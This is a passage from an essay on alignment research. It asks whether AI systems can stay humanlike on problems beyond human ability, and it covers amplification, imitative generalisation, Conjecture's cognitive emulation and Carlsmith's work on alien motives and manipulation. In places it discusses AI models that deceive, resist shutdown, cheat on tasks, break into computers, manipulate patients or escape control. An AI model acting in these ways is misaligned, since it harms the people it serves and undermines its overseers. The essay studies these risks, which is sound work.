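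Amplification is a better answer to the missing-behavior argument than a person with an enormous brain. In each round, developers can observe what a real person does with real answers from her helpers and compare the new model with that. However, they have to choose the person, her instructions, her working time and the number of rounds. Almost any sensible choice would lead to the same result on the tally, but on an open question in politics or medicine, two teams could choose differently and get different answers, each of which would be what a person with helpers said. Adding more levels might bring the two answers together, but the method doesn't ensure it.

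### Whether modest reasoners add up to understanding

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long critique of amplification, and Christiano answered it point by point. Christiano's training method needed so many examples that each simulated person could work for only a day, so Yudkowsky asked what a crowd of such people could achieve. He asked how people who know only arithmetic in the morning and can learn algebra by evening could ever invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses calculus. Acceleration gives people a rough picture of a second derivative, but he knew of no everyday picture that would explain Hessian-free optimization well enough for someone to build with it.

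He thought the workers might fail, since he was not sure that people of below-average intelligence who lived for one day would ever get as far as fire or the wheel, however many of them there were. Or they might succeed by passing around symbols whose overall purpose none of them understood. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about an English speaker who produces Chinese sentences by following written rules. The room as a whole may understand Chinese, but the person inside cannot use the language to order the dish he likes. Similarly, good people who carry out the steps of an algorithm they don't understand cannot make the algorithm good, because they can't tell whether it is using the calculus for good or for evil.

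Christiano replied that he had never meant to argue that a system with good parts must be good. He thought systems become dangerous through particular kinds of optimization, meaning a search for whatever scores highest by some measure. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't search this way and combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing such a search. He agreed that well-meaning agents can together carry out a harmful search, and that amplification works only if this can be avoided. He traced the disagreement to whether difficult thinking can be divided into small pieces, and proposed to settle it with experiments on simple, concrete tasks.

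They also disagreed about AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano had offered as a model for amplification. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, trains a network to predict what the search will recommend, and then searches again with the improved network. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go determine who wins, which provides an outside measure of success. He asked Christiano to imagine a network that chooses better moves the longer it runs, but only up to a point. A second network could save time by learning to predict the first one's later conclusions, but without an outside measure it could not get past the point where the first stops improving. A person with helpers likewise has only her own opinions and theirs. Christiano accepted that amplification does no better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he thought that people would eventually converge on good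 enough answers, even if each had only a short time.

Kripke's skeptic would deny this belief in convergence, since he thinks we have no idea what a person would do with vastly more capacity. The history of science gives Christiano some support, because understanding has accumulated over centuries even though each scientist lived for only a few decades of them. But scientists spend years learning what their predecessors knew, which a one-day worker cannot do. Yudkowsky allowed that a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos would partly overcome the difficulty and could do good things. Much of his objection is therefore to the short working day. That objection resembles the earlier worry that a frozen language model could read linear algebra textbooks but never build on them.

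The idealized answer is still defined despite Yudkowsky's objection, because 111,111 people with fixed instructions would produce some answer. But the objection removes one reason to trust that answer, which is that people gave it. None of the clerks who tally the hospital records knows how the count will turn out, and this does no harm because whoever designed the tally understands why it works. When nobody understands the method as a whole, the good intentions of the people who carry out its steps are no protection. This is also when developers would most want to know what a human would say.

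### Giving a person notes

Another approach gives the person better information but leaves her abilities unchanged. Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, describes a method she worked on with Christiano at OpenAI. Barnes counts it as a failure if a model gives a humanlike answer when it has learned enough to give a better one. She wants to copy the way people draw conclusions from evidence, so that the model answers as a person would if that person had learned from all the model's training data.

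Her example is a set of dog photographs with the breeds labeled. All the huskies in it happen to be standing on snow, and the system later has to recognize huskies on grass. A neural network might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf, or that it is any picture with many white pixels in the lower half. Both rules fit the labeled photographs, but people find the first far more plausible. The method uses this preference to choose a set of written notes, z, that maximizes

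log P_H(z) + Σᵢ log P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

Here P_H(z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see any data. P_H(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability people would assign to label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ if they accepted the notes. The sum runs over the labeled photographs. Notes score well if they are plausible and account for the labels.

Suppose there are ten husky photographs, all on snow, and that the two sets of notes do equally well on other breeds. People give the sensible notes a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the snow notes 1 in 100,000. With the sensible notes in hand, they give the label "husky" a probability of 0.90 for each photograph. With the snow notes they give it 0.95, because white pixels are easier to judge than a resemblance to wolves. In natural logarithms, the scores are:

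| Notes | Plausibility | Fit to ten photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −4.6 | −1.1 | −5.7 |
| A husky is any picture with a white lower half | −11.5 | −0.5 | −12.0 |

The sensible notes score highest, and people use them to label some of the new photographs, including huskies on grass. A model then learns to predict these labels. Because it trains on the same kind of photographs it will have to label, it does not have to guess how people would extend a rule to unfamiliar cases. In practice, Barnes would also train models to predict the human judgments of plausibility and fit, since nobody could score every possible set of notes by hand. She would ask people which of two candidates is more likely, because they find it hard to state such probabilities directly.

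The method responds to the missing-behavior argument by changing the input. A person who has never heard of huskies can label the photograph only with the notes, so providing them creates human behavior for the model to imitate. The notes can also contain ideas that no human has had. Suppose physicists give a strange new theory a prior probability of one in a billion, but each observation is twice as likely under that theory as under its best rival. Even if the rival started out nearly certain, the new theory becomes more probable after 30 observations. Neither imitating humans nor repeating known procedures allows for this.

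The same arithmetic can favor a bad rule. In the husky example, the snow notes fit each photograph slightly better, so their score catches up as the collection grows. With 128 huskies on snow and none on grass, the snow notes score higher. If people using the snow notes gave a labeled husky on grass a probability of only 0.01, that one photograph would offset about 83 of the snowy ones. Human judgments of plausibility therefore help only while competing notes fit the data about equally well, as they do in Barnes's own version of the example.

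The larger difficulty is that people may not be able to use the notes. Barnes doubts that text can convey everything a vision model has learned about images, and she finds it even less clear how written instructions could help a person understand protein folding. One remedy is to let z be a neural network with labels on its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". A blind person could then identify a husky by checking which labeled parts respond to the photograph, without going through it pixel by pixel. But this works only if the labels are true. If someone labels the snow detector "husky", the network does just as well on the training photographs, and people have to notice that no ears or tail contribute to the result. Notes that are too long to read might also require amplification, and Yudkowsky's objection would then apply again. Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal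 than an algorithm".

### Whether an enhanced person has one opinion

A person learns facts from notes, and those facts can change what she wants. Moral philosophers have studied this effect because some of them define a person's good as whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed. David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) criticized these full-information accounts. To compare two lives fairly, a fully informed person would have to know what living each one is like. But part of the experience of growing up in an isolated religious community is not knowing how other people live, and she can't have that experience while fully informed. If she experiences the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, nobody can say how she would react.

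Rosati adds that what a person makes of new information depends on her character, and that enough information could change her character. The enhanced person might be so different from the original that her opinion would have no special authority. We could require her character to stay the same, but then we would have to decide which traits count as part of it.

This objection doesn't apply to the clerk's tally of hospital records, because the order in which she reads them doesn't change the total. But it may apply when the question is whether a treatment that gives patients four more months is worth its side effects. A person who could take in every record might reach a different opinion if she began with the patients who were grateful than if she began with those who regretted the treatment. She could work toward a reflective equilibrium, in which her principles agree with her judgments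 about particular cases, but she might reach a different equilibrium depending on where she started.

A defender could accept this and rely only on the conclusions that a person would reach under every reasonable enhancement. She would not approve of falsifying the records to make the hospital look better, whatever order she read them in. But the enhanced versions of her might disagree about the side effects, and then the system would have no human answer to give. It could still report how long the patients lived and what they said about the treatment, and leave the choice to the next patient.

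## Copying human reasoning steps instead of human answers

Even where an enhanced person would have no single opinion, developers can ask how a person would approach the problem. On this view, a system is humanlike if a person could take and follow each step of its reasoning, even when the result is beyond anyone, so nobody needs to know what a human would have answered. Each step is a separate, small input. If people can handle all the steps, every comparison between the system and a person takes place inside X_H, as it did for the clerk adding long numbers.

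Taken literally, this standard is too easy to meet, because computers do everything by simple operations that a person could carry out on paper. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce a word. A student could do any one of them, but doing them all at ten seconds each would take her about 32,000 years, and she still wouldn't know why the model chose that word. The steps therefore have to be of the size at which people reason, such as "this move loses the knight", and they have to be the steps that actually led to the answer.

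### Conjecture's proposal

Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". "Emulation" is meant in the computing sense, so a component only has to produce what human reasoning would produce, with nothing unaccounted for going on in the background. It can be a neural network or ordinary code, and Conjecture does not want to simulate neurons. Conjecture compares this to the programming language Rust, which prevents certain memory errors by default and makes programmers write "unsafe" wherever they switch the protection off.

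Conjecture wants similar labels on the parts of a system that work for reasons nobody understands. It calls these parts "Magic", and includes most of modern machine learning and much human intuition. It accepts that useful systems will contain some Magic, but wants as little as possible. Cognitive emulation is supposed to be trustworthy because people understand the finished system. Uploading would copy a particular person's brain into a computer, and the copy would be as opaque as the brain, so people would have to trust the copying process instead.

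Conjecture argues that if developers understand the parts of a system, they can predict what the whole can do and keep its abilities within a roughly human range. Society has long experience with that range, and its laws assume that nobody's abilities go far beyond it. Conjecture's test is whether cognitive emulations could replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how it behaves. When the emulations fail, they should fail as people do. Conjecture claims that we know roughly the conditions under which human thinking works, not that it is safe under all conditions. The company would not expect it to remain safe through 100,000 years of self-improvement, for example.

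The proposal thus keeps systems away from inputs beyond human competence, which avoids the missing-behavior argument more than it answers it. But Conjecture also hopes that these systems would vastly speed up work on the safety of superintelligent AI, a problem people have not solved. For that to happen, human reasoning steps would have to produce results that humans have not reached, while the system stays within the range of human competence.

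### What Conjecture built

A few months later, Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) described libraries of "macros" that each do one human-level task under a person's supervision. Users could read how the system worked and edit its method. Conjecture wrote that it intended such systems to be less powerful than superintelligence.

In *2 Years* (2024), Connor Leahy, who co-founded and ran the company, wrote that his team divided cognitive tasks into primitive building blocks. Combinations of language models and ordinary software then performed each block with "perfect accuracy", and the team assembled the blocks into larger tasks. He gave no test results to support the accuracy claim. He wrote that a cognitive emulation might write worse poetry than GPT-4, but would do ten simple tasks in order every time. He also said the company was already working with its first business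 customers.

By the end of that year, cognitive emulation had become the last of five phases in a longer plan. In *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, Leahy and Alfour (2024) presented two products from the early phases: Tactics.dev, a platform for running small programs that call language models, and CTAC, a programming language for writing them. They called CTAC an early proof of concept. They said they had also done a fair amount of work on the final phase, but they put off explaining what human cognition is until "another day".

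Leahy and Alfour give an example of why readable parts are not enough. In Voyager, a system that plays the video game Minecraft, GPT-4 writes short programs, or "skills", which later skills can reuse. People can read every skill, and some are sensible, such as one for crafting a chest. But Voyager also produced one for catching five fish safely and a second version of one for mining five pieces of coal. Leahy and Alfour warn that a library that grows like this soon becomes too complicated to manage.

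Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. None of the four Conjecture publications described here reports a test of a finished cognitive emulation, so the case for it still rests on argument.

### A proof of 10,000 steps

Mathematics supports the reply best, because people can check a proof one step at a time. Imagine a machine prints a proof of a famous conjecture in 10,000 numbered steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a rule that students know. At ten minutes a step and eight hours a day, a student could check them all in about 208 days and would then have good reason to believe the conjecture. But no one could keep enough of the proof in mind to see why it works.

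Her checking would be quite reliable. If the machine gets one step in 10,000 wrong and its errors are independent, a 10,000-step proof has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad step. If she overlooks one bad step in a hundred, the chance that she misses any in the whole proof is about 1%.

It is harder to say whether the machine reasoned like a human. The rules that make a step valid are human rules, and mathematicians would accept each step, but the rules don't determine which step to take. If the student would accept any of 20 different steps at each point, there are 20^10,000, or about 10^13,010, valid sequences of 10,000 steps. Nearly all of them prove nothing of interest, and the machine's achievement was to choose one that proves the conjecture.

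Suppose step 4,217 defines a strange function that the proof does not use until step 9,000. The student can confirm that the definition is legitimate, but she can't see what it is for. If we gave ten mathematicians the first 4,216 steps and asked them to continue, most would probably simplify something or give up. So we can compare the machine's choice with what humans would do, but the two differ, and the machine would not have finished the proof if it had chosen as the mathematicians did.

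A defender can reply that great mathematicians also choose steps that their colleagues would not. Leahy and Alfour mention forcing, a technique for showing that certain statements cannot be proved from the usual axioms of set theory. Hardly anyone would have taken its steps before its invention in the 1960s, but graduate students now learn it, because people could understand what the steps were for. This suggests a weaker test, which counts a choice as humanlike if a person could recognize the reason for it once someone explained it. Mathematicians mostly pass on such techniques by word of mouth, and Leahy and Alfour want to collect them in a form that software can reuse.

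The long proof could pass this test if the machine organized it well. The machine could divide the theorem into ten claims, each of those into ten smaller ones, and so on, reaching the 10,000 steps after four divisions. A reader could then find out why step 4,217 was there by reading four lists, only 40 entries in all. If every list made sense as a way to establish the claim above it, people could follow the reasons at any level, although nobody could hold them all in mind at once.

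But there may be no such division. The strange function may be in the proof only because the machine tried a billion functions and this one worked. The machine could still invent a purpose for it afterwards, and the student could not tell from the page whether that purpose had guided the search.

Even a perfect copy of human choices can produce something that no human would. Suppose a model chooses each step exactly as mathematicians do and has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding a proof on each run. If its developers run it ten billion times and discard the failures, they can expect about ten proofs. A mathematician could have taken every step in them for her usual reasons, but the developers got the proofs by discarding billions of failures, and nothing in how she works corresponds to that. This is harmless in mathematics because a checker only has to confirm that each proof is valid.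 If the developers were choosing among business plans by predicted profit, the winning plan could consist of ordinary steps and still do something that no one intended. This is close to Yudkowsky's objection to amplification, that having good people carry out the steps cannot make the whole method good.

### The edge of the human range

A system that copies human reasoning steps can still exceed human ability. Leahy claims that if a cognitive emulation can do a task once, it can do it any number of times without fault. People cannot do this, since even a careful person's slips add up over a long calculation. The perfect reliability that Leahy offers as a selling point is therefore enough, with no other improvement, to take a system beyond what people can do.

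Speed has a similar effect. One reader of the 2023 proposal asked whether a system still has human-level ability if it writes in seconds what takes a person hours, or answers every email at once. Others noted that developers could run many fast copies together, which might do thousands of years of human work. Such systems would fail Conjecture's replacement test, because an office where everyone answers immediately behaves differently from the old one, even if each answer is humanlike.

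Three readers who published a list of questions doubted that understanding a system would let anyone forecast its abilities. They wrote that if we fully understood a two-year-old's brain, we could say what the child can do now, but not necessarily what she will be able to do at thirty. One of them argued that people and advanced AI systems can both, in principle, compute anything computable, so what matters is how quickly they do it and how often they make mistakes. Predicting how fast error rates fall with experience might be just as hard for an understandable system as for any other.

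It is also unclear where the human range ends. Another reader pointed out that people were bad at arithmetic until they had positional numerals, and then became surprisingly good at it. Someone who hadn't learned classical mechanics could have looked into Einstein's mind and understood nothing. The steps a person can follow depend on what they have learned, so a system's reasoning might be within the human range by the standards of one century and outside it by those of another.

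Readers also asked for things the proposal lacked, such as a list of its building blocks, examples of powerful systems that people understand, and an experiment that would count as part of the program. The later publications partly answer these requests by describing hybrids of language models and software and the tools for making them, but they do not list the basic steps of human reasoning. The language models inside the building blocks are also no less opaque than others. A person can read what passes between the blocks, but the processing within each block may not be humanlike at all.

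Some readers doubted the safety case even for systems with no more than human abilities. One asked whether developers wouldn't need to know what makes people safe before they could build a system that is safe for the same reasons. Another said we don't have much experience building safe systems out of people, and cited the race between AI companies as evidence. A defender replied that only some people need to be trustworthy, because developers could emulate those people. Developers could also inspect an emulation, edit it and rerun it in thousands of tests, which nobody can do with a person.

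The proposal's critics were probably right about competitiveness. Conjecture calls its own approach slower, and compares it to Deep Blue, a chess computer that required a lot of hand-built human knowledge, as against AlphaZero, which is simpler and much stronger. One critic said that researchers had tried for decades to build reasoning out of parts and got nowhere until they turned to opaque neural networks. Another reader answered similar doubts by pointing to the sequencing of the human genome, where a competitor with a different method started about seven years late and finished at about the same time. Leahy and Alfour's roadmap does not rely on catching up, because it assumes that humanity will choose not to build superintelligence directly.

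### Whether human text teaches human thinking

If language models learned human reasoning steps by training on human writing, nobody would have to build those steps by hand. Six weeks after Conjecture's proposal appeared, Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that we should not expect models to learn them this way. GPTs are language models that learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in text from the internet. Yudkowsky argued that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it. He was responding to the view, which many people held, that such a model could not become more intelligent than the people who wrote the text.

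A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author only had to choose the primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right gets the product first, so it has to factor it to predict the next number. No unaided person could do that for large primes. Other text is hard to predict for more ordinary reasons. A scientific paper reports results that its authors did not know in advance, and a writer may spend hours on a verse that the model has to predict as it goes along.

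An actress who knows someone well enough to foresee his errors can play him convincingly without being prone to those errors herself. Yudkowsky concluded that the task GPTs train on is harder than being a human, and different from it. He thought it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking as people do. He did not claim that the models of the time were already more capable than people, and said that GPT-4 was in many ways less capable.

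Christiano, replying in the comments the same day, agreed that GPTs are predictors and that in the limit they would become much smarter than humans and think very differently. But he thought the training objective left open the important question of whether a model would do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a human would say, or *by* predicting what a human would say. He suggested comparing a model's direct prediction of how a news story will turn out with the forecast it reaches by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second forecast is better, the model has learned useful reasoning steps from people, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do when people take them.

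That is nearly what Conjecture wanted for chess, and on Christiano's account it might come from ordinary training. He expected models to transform the world well before they reached the point where human steps would be almost useless to them, so whether those steps help would be an empirical question for the systems that matter first. His comparison alone would not settle it, because writing out steps also gives a model more computation before it answers, which might help even if the words themselves did not.

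Christiano also objected to calling the task harder than being human. His example was a game of rock, paper, scissors in which you see an encrypted copy of your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a player who ignores the message still wins a third of the time. We can infer little about a system that does a task imperfectly from how hard the task is to do perfectly, and GPTs are far from perfect prediction.

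Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, made a related criticism the next day. He accepted that the task has no ceiling at human level, but denied that this distinguishes GPTs from people, because human brains also learn partly by predicting what their senses will report. (Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws the same comparison from predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience.) In Kulveit's view, the important factor is how each system uses its limited resources. A model can often predict a systematic error with the fewest resources by repeating the process that caused it. For example, it can predict Smith's sums by adding without carrying, as he does. His random slips are as hard to predict as lottery numbers, so a model with limited resources would not learn to predict each one. Limited resources can therefore push a model toward human thinking,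 though Kulveit added that differences in architecture can also lead it to predict human output in a very inhuman way.

Two other commenters disagreed about whether prediction limits ability in practice. One, titotal, imagined a future GPT trained only on human chess games. He thought it would learn to play like Magnus Carlsen and lose badly to the chess program Stockfish. Tom Shlomi replied that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. If the record of each game begins with the winner, a good enough predictor that is told White wins might produce moves better than any human's. But titotal, who couldn't rule out that such a model would beat the best human, said it would still be matching patterns in human games.

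Yudkowsky was right that training on human text doesn't limit a model to human ability, and Christiano and Kulveit both accepted this. His further claim, that humanlike thinking would be surprising, is much weaker, because it infers how a limited system works from what perfect performance would require. But the replies don't show that we should expect humanlike thinking either. They are consistent with a model having learned human steps on some problems and something quite different on others, and we can't tell which from the training objective.

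The text is also a poor record of how people reason. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and leave out most of the failed attempts, and an answer key gives the answers without the working. A model that predicts the answer key gets credit for the right answer regardless of how it got there. Reinforcement learning, which Conjecture listed in 2023 as part of the usual way to build AI systems, can work the same way if developers reward only correct answers.

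Developers who want humanlike steps therefore have to build them in, as Conjecture proposed, or verify them in the finished system. Verifying them takes more than reading what the system writes. If a model writes that a patient is allergic to penicillin and then recommends a different antibiotic, the developers can delete the allergy from both the patient's record and the model's reasoning and let it continue. If it still avoids penicillin and has no other reason to, the allergy was probably not why it did so the first time. If it switches to penicillin, the allergy did affect the choice, and a doctor would recognize the reason because she knows what allergies do. The same test could confirm that the rest of the proof depends on the strange function at step 4,217, but not that anyone would have had a reason to try it.

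## Humanlike motives and concepts on problems humans cannot solve

Even if no person would have had a reason to try the strange function, the machine can truthfully tell the student that it tried a billion functions and this one worked. This suggests another reply to the missing-behavior argument. A system doesn't need human skill and may solve problems in ways no person would, but human conduct, such as honesty and restraint, should still carry over, along with the concepts people use to judge it.

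### An honest report of an inhuman result

Suppose a system has factored the 100-digit number. It is honest if it reports the two factors and lies if it says it failed. No unaided person could do the factoring, but anyone can tell which report is the lie, because honesty depends on whether speakers say what they believe. So although the factoring problem is outside X_H, the choice between giving the factors and hiding them is inside it. The argument's second premise, that there is no competent human response, is false of that choice.

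People can also judge a system's restraint on problems they cannot solve. If the system breaks into another company's computers to speed up its search, they can recognize the break-in without following the search.

People sometimes lie and break in, so their behavior can't be the standard on its own. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls a motive humanlike if it is built from human concepts, whether or not any person has it. By this definition, a machine that wanted only to make paperclips would have a humanlike motive if it meant the same thing by "paperclip" as people do. An honest system would likewise need a concept of honesty close enough to the human one. The standard is then how people would judge an action, and they could judge even actions that no person could perform.

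A very capable system will know what people mean by honesty, but it will be honest only if it also cares about being honest.

### Why motives might turn out alien

Carlsmith wrote his essay partly in reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. By his account, they argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behavior in training. The world that best satisfied those drives would be almost worthless to people. A superintelligent system could take control and create that world, so building one with anything like current methods would end in disaster.

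Yudkowsky and Soares's favorite comparison is with evolution. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, but people came to want sex and rich food. For a long time these wants led to children. Then people invented contraception and ice cream, and it became obvious that they had never wanted descendants as such. Motives that serve the intended goal in every familiar situation can stop serving it when technology adds new options. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as saying that a superintelligent AI would constantly face situations radically unlike its training, "just by virtue of being more intelligent and having more options."

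They have in mind a larger failure than a system that values everything people value except music. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that training may get parts of the goal roughly right on familiar inputs, but that whatever best satisfies those parts on other inputs will be very different from what the developers hoped for. This is a serious problem for the reply from conduct, since a system that seems to value honesty may value something that only coincided with honesty in training.

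Carlsmith is unsure that the motives must be alien. Evolution could not make people want reproductive fitness directly, because nobody had the concept until recently. Language models learn what "honest" means from human text before developers train them as assistants, so that training can use the concept. He also thinks that fairly basic training has produced assistants whose good behavior extends reasonably well to new requests. He complains that pessimists count strange incidents as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many uneventful cases as evidence that it is easy.

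One reader replied that the uneventful cases are weak evidence against pessimism, because a system that cares only about reward would also behave well as long as it could not escape its developers' control. This is a fair reply, but the uneventful cases do count against the simpler claim that machine learning cannot carry good behavior over to new inputs at all.

Joe Carlsmith still finds it plausible that today's methods produce alien motives. In a December 2025 talk, he read from the reasoning of a model that was deciding whether to cheat on a task and kept repeating phrases such as "they parted illusions". He said that one could reasonably get the impression of an alien mind that might betray you. When he wrote his essay, he had not seen an especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange goal of its own. Models that deceived people or resisted shutdown mostly seemed to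 be pursuing a recognizable aim, such as finishing a task. He added that this could change fast.

### Behaving well enough with unfamiliar motives

Carlsmith agrees with the pessimists about what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, a system that people would trust to reshape the future without accepting correction. If its goals were slightly wrong and it pursued them hard enough, the result could be worthless. But he thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions safely. These systems need to reject certain actions, such as lying to their users or resisting shutdown, even when those actions would help with the task.

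A rule about actions works differently from a goal. An agent that follows a rule against lying checks whether the statement it is about to make is a lie. It does not try to minimize the number of lies in the world, or even the number of lies it will tell over time. It would refuse to lie today even if it predicted that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later.

Carlsmith compares such a system to an image classifier. Someone can alter a photograph of a gorilla so that a classifier labels it a school bus, while people still see a gorilla. The classifier evidently doesn't recognize animals the way people do, but it may still be reliable on photographs unlike those it trained on. He likens choosing a picture of a cat from a set to choosing, from the available actions, one that fits a common-sense reading of some instructions. If training on accurate examples carries over well to new pictures,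 he expects it can carry over to new actions too, as long as the system is not deliberately misleading its developers. He says he is not an expert on the evidence about classifiers.

The comparison also explains why he worries less about rules than about goals. It takes a less exact concept of a cat to recognize one in an unusual photograph than to produce the most catlike picture possible. Similarly, a system that only screens out dishonest actions may need a less exact concept of honesty than one that tries to be as honest as it can.

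He calls a slightly inhuman concept of honesty "schmonesty". It agrees with honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. Two people, Bob and Sally, may likewise agree about honesty in nearly every ordinary case but disagree in some strange hypothetical ones. If you trust Sally in an unusual situation, that difference is a reason to doubt Bob somewhat, but not to assume he will lie. Safety therefore requires only that schmonesty give acceptable results on the dangerous inputs that actually occur.

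Carlsmith writes that good generalization to new inputs "is effectively what 'human-like-ness' consists in". If the two are the same thing, humanlikeness can't also be the reason to expect good generalization. His safety argument still holds, since it depends only on how the system behaves, but someone still has to specify which behavior on a new input would be good.

The comparison with cats does not account for how the system chooses among the options that pass. Suppose a system drafts 100,000 business plans, half of them dishonest, and its concept of honesty wrongly passes one dishonest plan in 10,000. About five dishonest plans will pass, along with the 50,000 honest ones. If the system chooses among these at random, it has about a one in 10,000 chance of picking a dishonest plan. But if it chooses the most profitable plan, and dishonest plans tend to make more money, it will probably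 pick one of the five. Pictures that fool a classifier usually come from somebody searching for them. Here, the system's own search for profit finds the dishonest plans that its concept of honesty wrongly passes.

Carlsmith points out that the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem would arise even for a system with perfectly human standards. If there are many ways to take over the world, a rule against lying will leave some that involve no lies. He therefore wants developers to limit the system's options as well as its motives. It also matters how much weight the system gives the rule. If it gives the rule too little weight, it will lie when the prize is large enough, and if it treats the rule as absolute, it may become obsessed with the slight chance that any sentence counts as a lie.

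The remaining disagreement is about how unfamiliar the dangerous inputs will be. Carlsmith thinks developers might be able to increase a system's abilities only in settings where it has no dangerous options, and then train and test it at its new level. They could also keep checking a random sample of its real work, so that the cases they don't check are like those they do. This would reduce the jump to new situations that Yudkowsky and Soares fear. But the checkers would have to evaluate work beyond human ability, probably with help from other AI systems. Even when a statement would clearly count as a lie, they couldn't recognize it as one unless they could find out what the system believes, which is the difficulty with the reporter in the vault example.

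Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems that are smarter than people and have alien motives. If developers ever had to do so, he would want to move quickly to better methods.

### Extending a concept to a new case

Some new cases are hard to judge even for someone who knows all the facts. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats philosophy as the way people extend their concepts to such cases. The usual method aims at reflective equilibrium. When a person's principles conflict with her judgments about particular cases, she may revise either, and may give some weight to how simple or appealing a principle is.

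People can start with the same concept, consider the same cases, and still reach different equilibria. For example, a natural first principle about lying is that a person lies if she says something she believes to be false. But an actor who says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark isn't lying, so we add that the speaker must want the listener to believe it. Now suppose a buyer asks whether a used car has ever been in a crash, and the seller, who knows that its previous owner crashed it, replies that he has never crashed it himself. Some people would call this a lie and widen the principle. Others would keep the principle and say that he misled the buyer without lying.

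Carlsmith compares familiar cases to training data and strange ones to out-of-distribution inputs. His example of a strange case is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. He suspects there may be no objectively correct way to extend existing moral practice to this question. People may still want an AI to extend it their way, because it is theirs, even if they can't say exactly what their way is. Teaching this to an AI may be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching mathematics. No experiment can show that a moral conclusion is wrong, so developers would lack the kind of feedback that corrects mistakes in science.

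If Carlsmith is right, the human verdict on some inputs is whatever people would reach by reflecting in their own way, and different people may reach different verdicts. He accepts this and treats the question of whose philosophy an AI should use as similar to the question of whom it should be aligned to, leaving both open. One reader objected that people disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. This reader argued that an AI would have to either impose one tradition on everybody or reproduce the whole range, and found neither acceptable. Another reader doubted that reflective equilibrium should be part of the target, since some philosophers reject it as an account of how to justify moral beliefs.

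Much of this disagreement does little harm. Someone who values life may not know whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer program is alive, but whatever makes her unsure also makes the pattern matter less to her. And nobody needs a theory of ethics to see that an AI should not kill people or secretly copy itself to other machines.

### Manipulation by methods nobody understands

Manipulation is Carlsmith's example of a concept that is unclear and extremely important. He thinks it would be a catastrophe if AI systems systematically manipulated people. People agree that brainwashing is manipulation but are much less sure about emotional rhetoric. Highly capable systems would constantly have to judge what counts as manipulation, because they could predict how people will respond to their words far better than parents can with their children or advertisers with their customers.

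Often an AI system could not ask humans whether they approve of a method. Carlsmith imagines a system considering some interaction with a million bots through a complicated data structure, which it can't explain to any human. In other cases there may be no time to ask. The wording of the question can also influence the answer, since the system may know that people will approve of the method under one description and object to it under another.

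The treatment that gives patients four more months but causes side effects is a simpler example. Suppose a system predicts that a certain patient will accept the treatment if it describes the extra months first, and refuse if it describes the side effects first. It would tell her the same true things in either order. A doctor who didn't know about this effect could begin with either, and no one would accuse the doctor of manipulation. But the system has predicted what each order will lead to. It could choose the order at random, but then chance would settle the patient's decision. It could ask her which she would like to hear first, but it may be able to predict that answer too.

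People can still reach a clear verdict on the purpose of a method even when nobody can follow the method. If the system chooses the order because the hospital earns more from patients who accept, most people would call that manipulation without needing to understand how the system made its prediction. The same is true of the million bots if their purpose is to get her signature whatever she thinks of the treatment.

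People also have a standard for informing someone well. After the conversation, the patient should be able to say how much time the treatment is likely to give her and what it may do to her. Choosing words by their predicted effect can't be wrong in general, because a good teacher predicts which explanation a pupil will understand and uses that one. If presenting the facts in one order leaves the patient confused, the system should use the other order.

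But suppose the patient understands the information equally well in whichever order the system presents it, yet accepts the treatment after one order and refuses it after the other. A system that sincerely believes the treatment is best for her could choose the order that leads her to accept. Some people would see this as good care and others as manipulation. Human speakers have seldom been able to predict such effects on a particular listener, so they have had little need for a rule about using them. If the system asked a thousand people for a rule, their answers would depend partly on how it phrased the question. It would have many conflicting human responses, rather than none as with the ten billion words of records, and the concept of manipulation doesn't determine which to follow.

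Schmonesty is also least likely to be good enough in these cases. Carlsmith acknowledges that subtler questions may require an AI's concepts, and its way of extending them, to match the human ones more closely. For most such questions, he suggests that developers wait until they have built systems that don't go rogue and that help with less delicate work, then use those systems to study the harder questions. The question of manipulation can't wait, since even those first systems might be able to manipulate the researchers who rely on them. One reader commented that a world in which this is a real problem is "absurdly dangerous".

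### Building in human social drives

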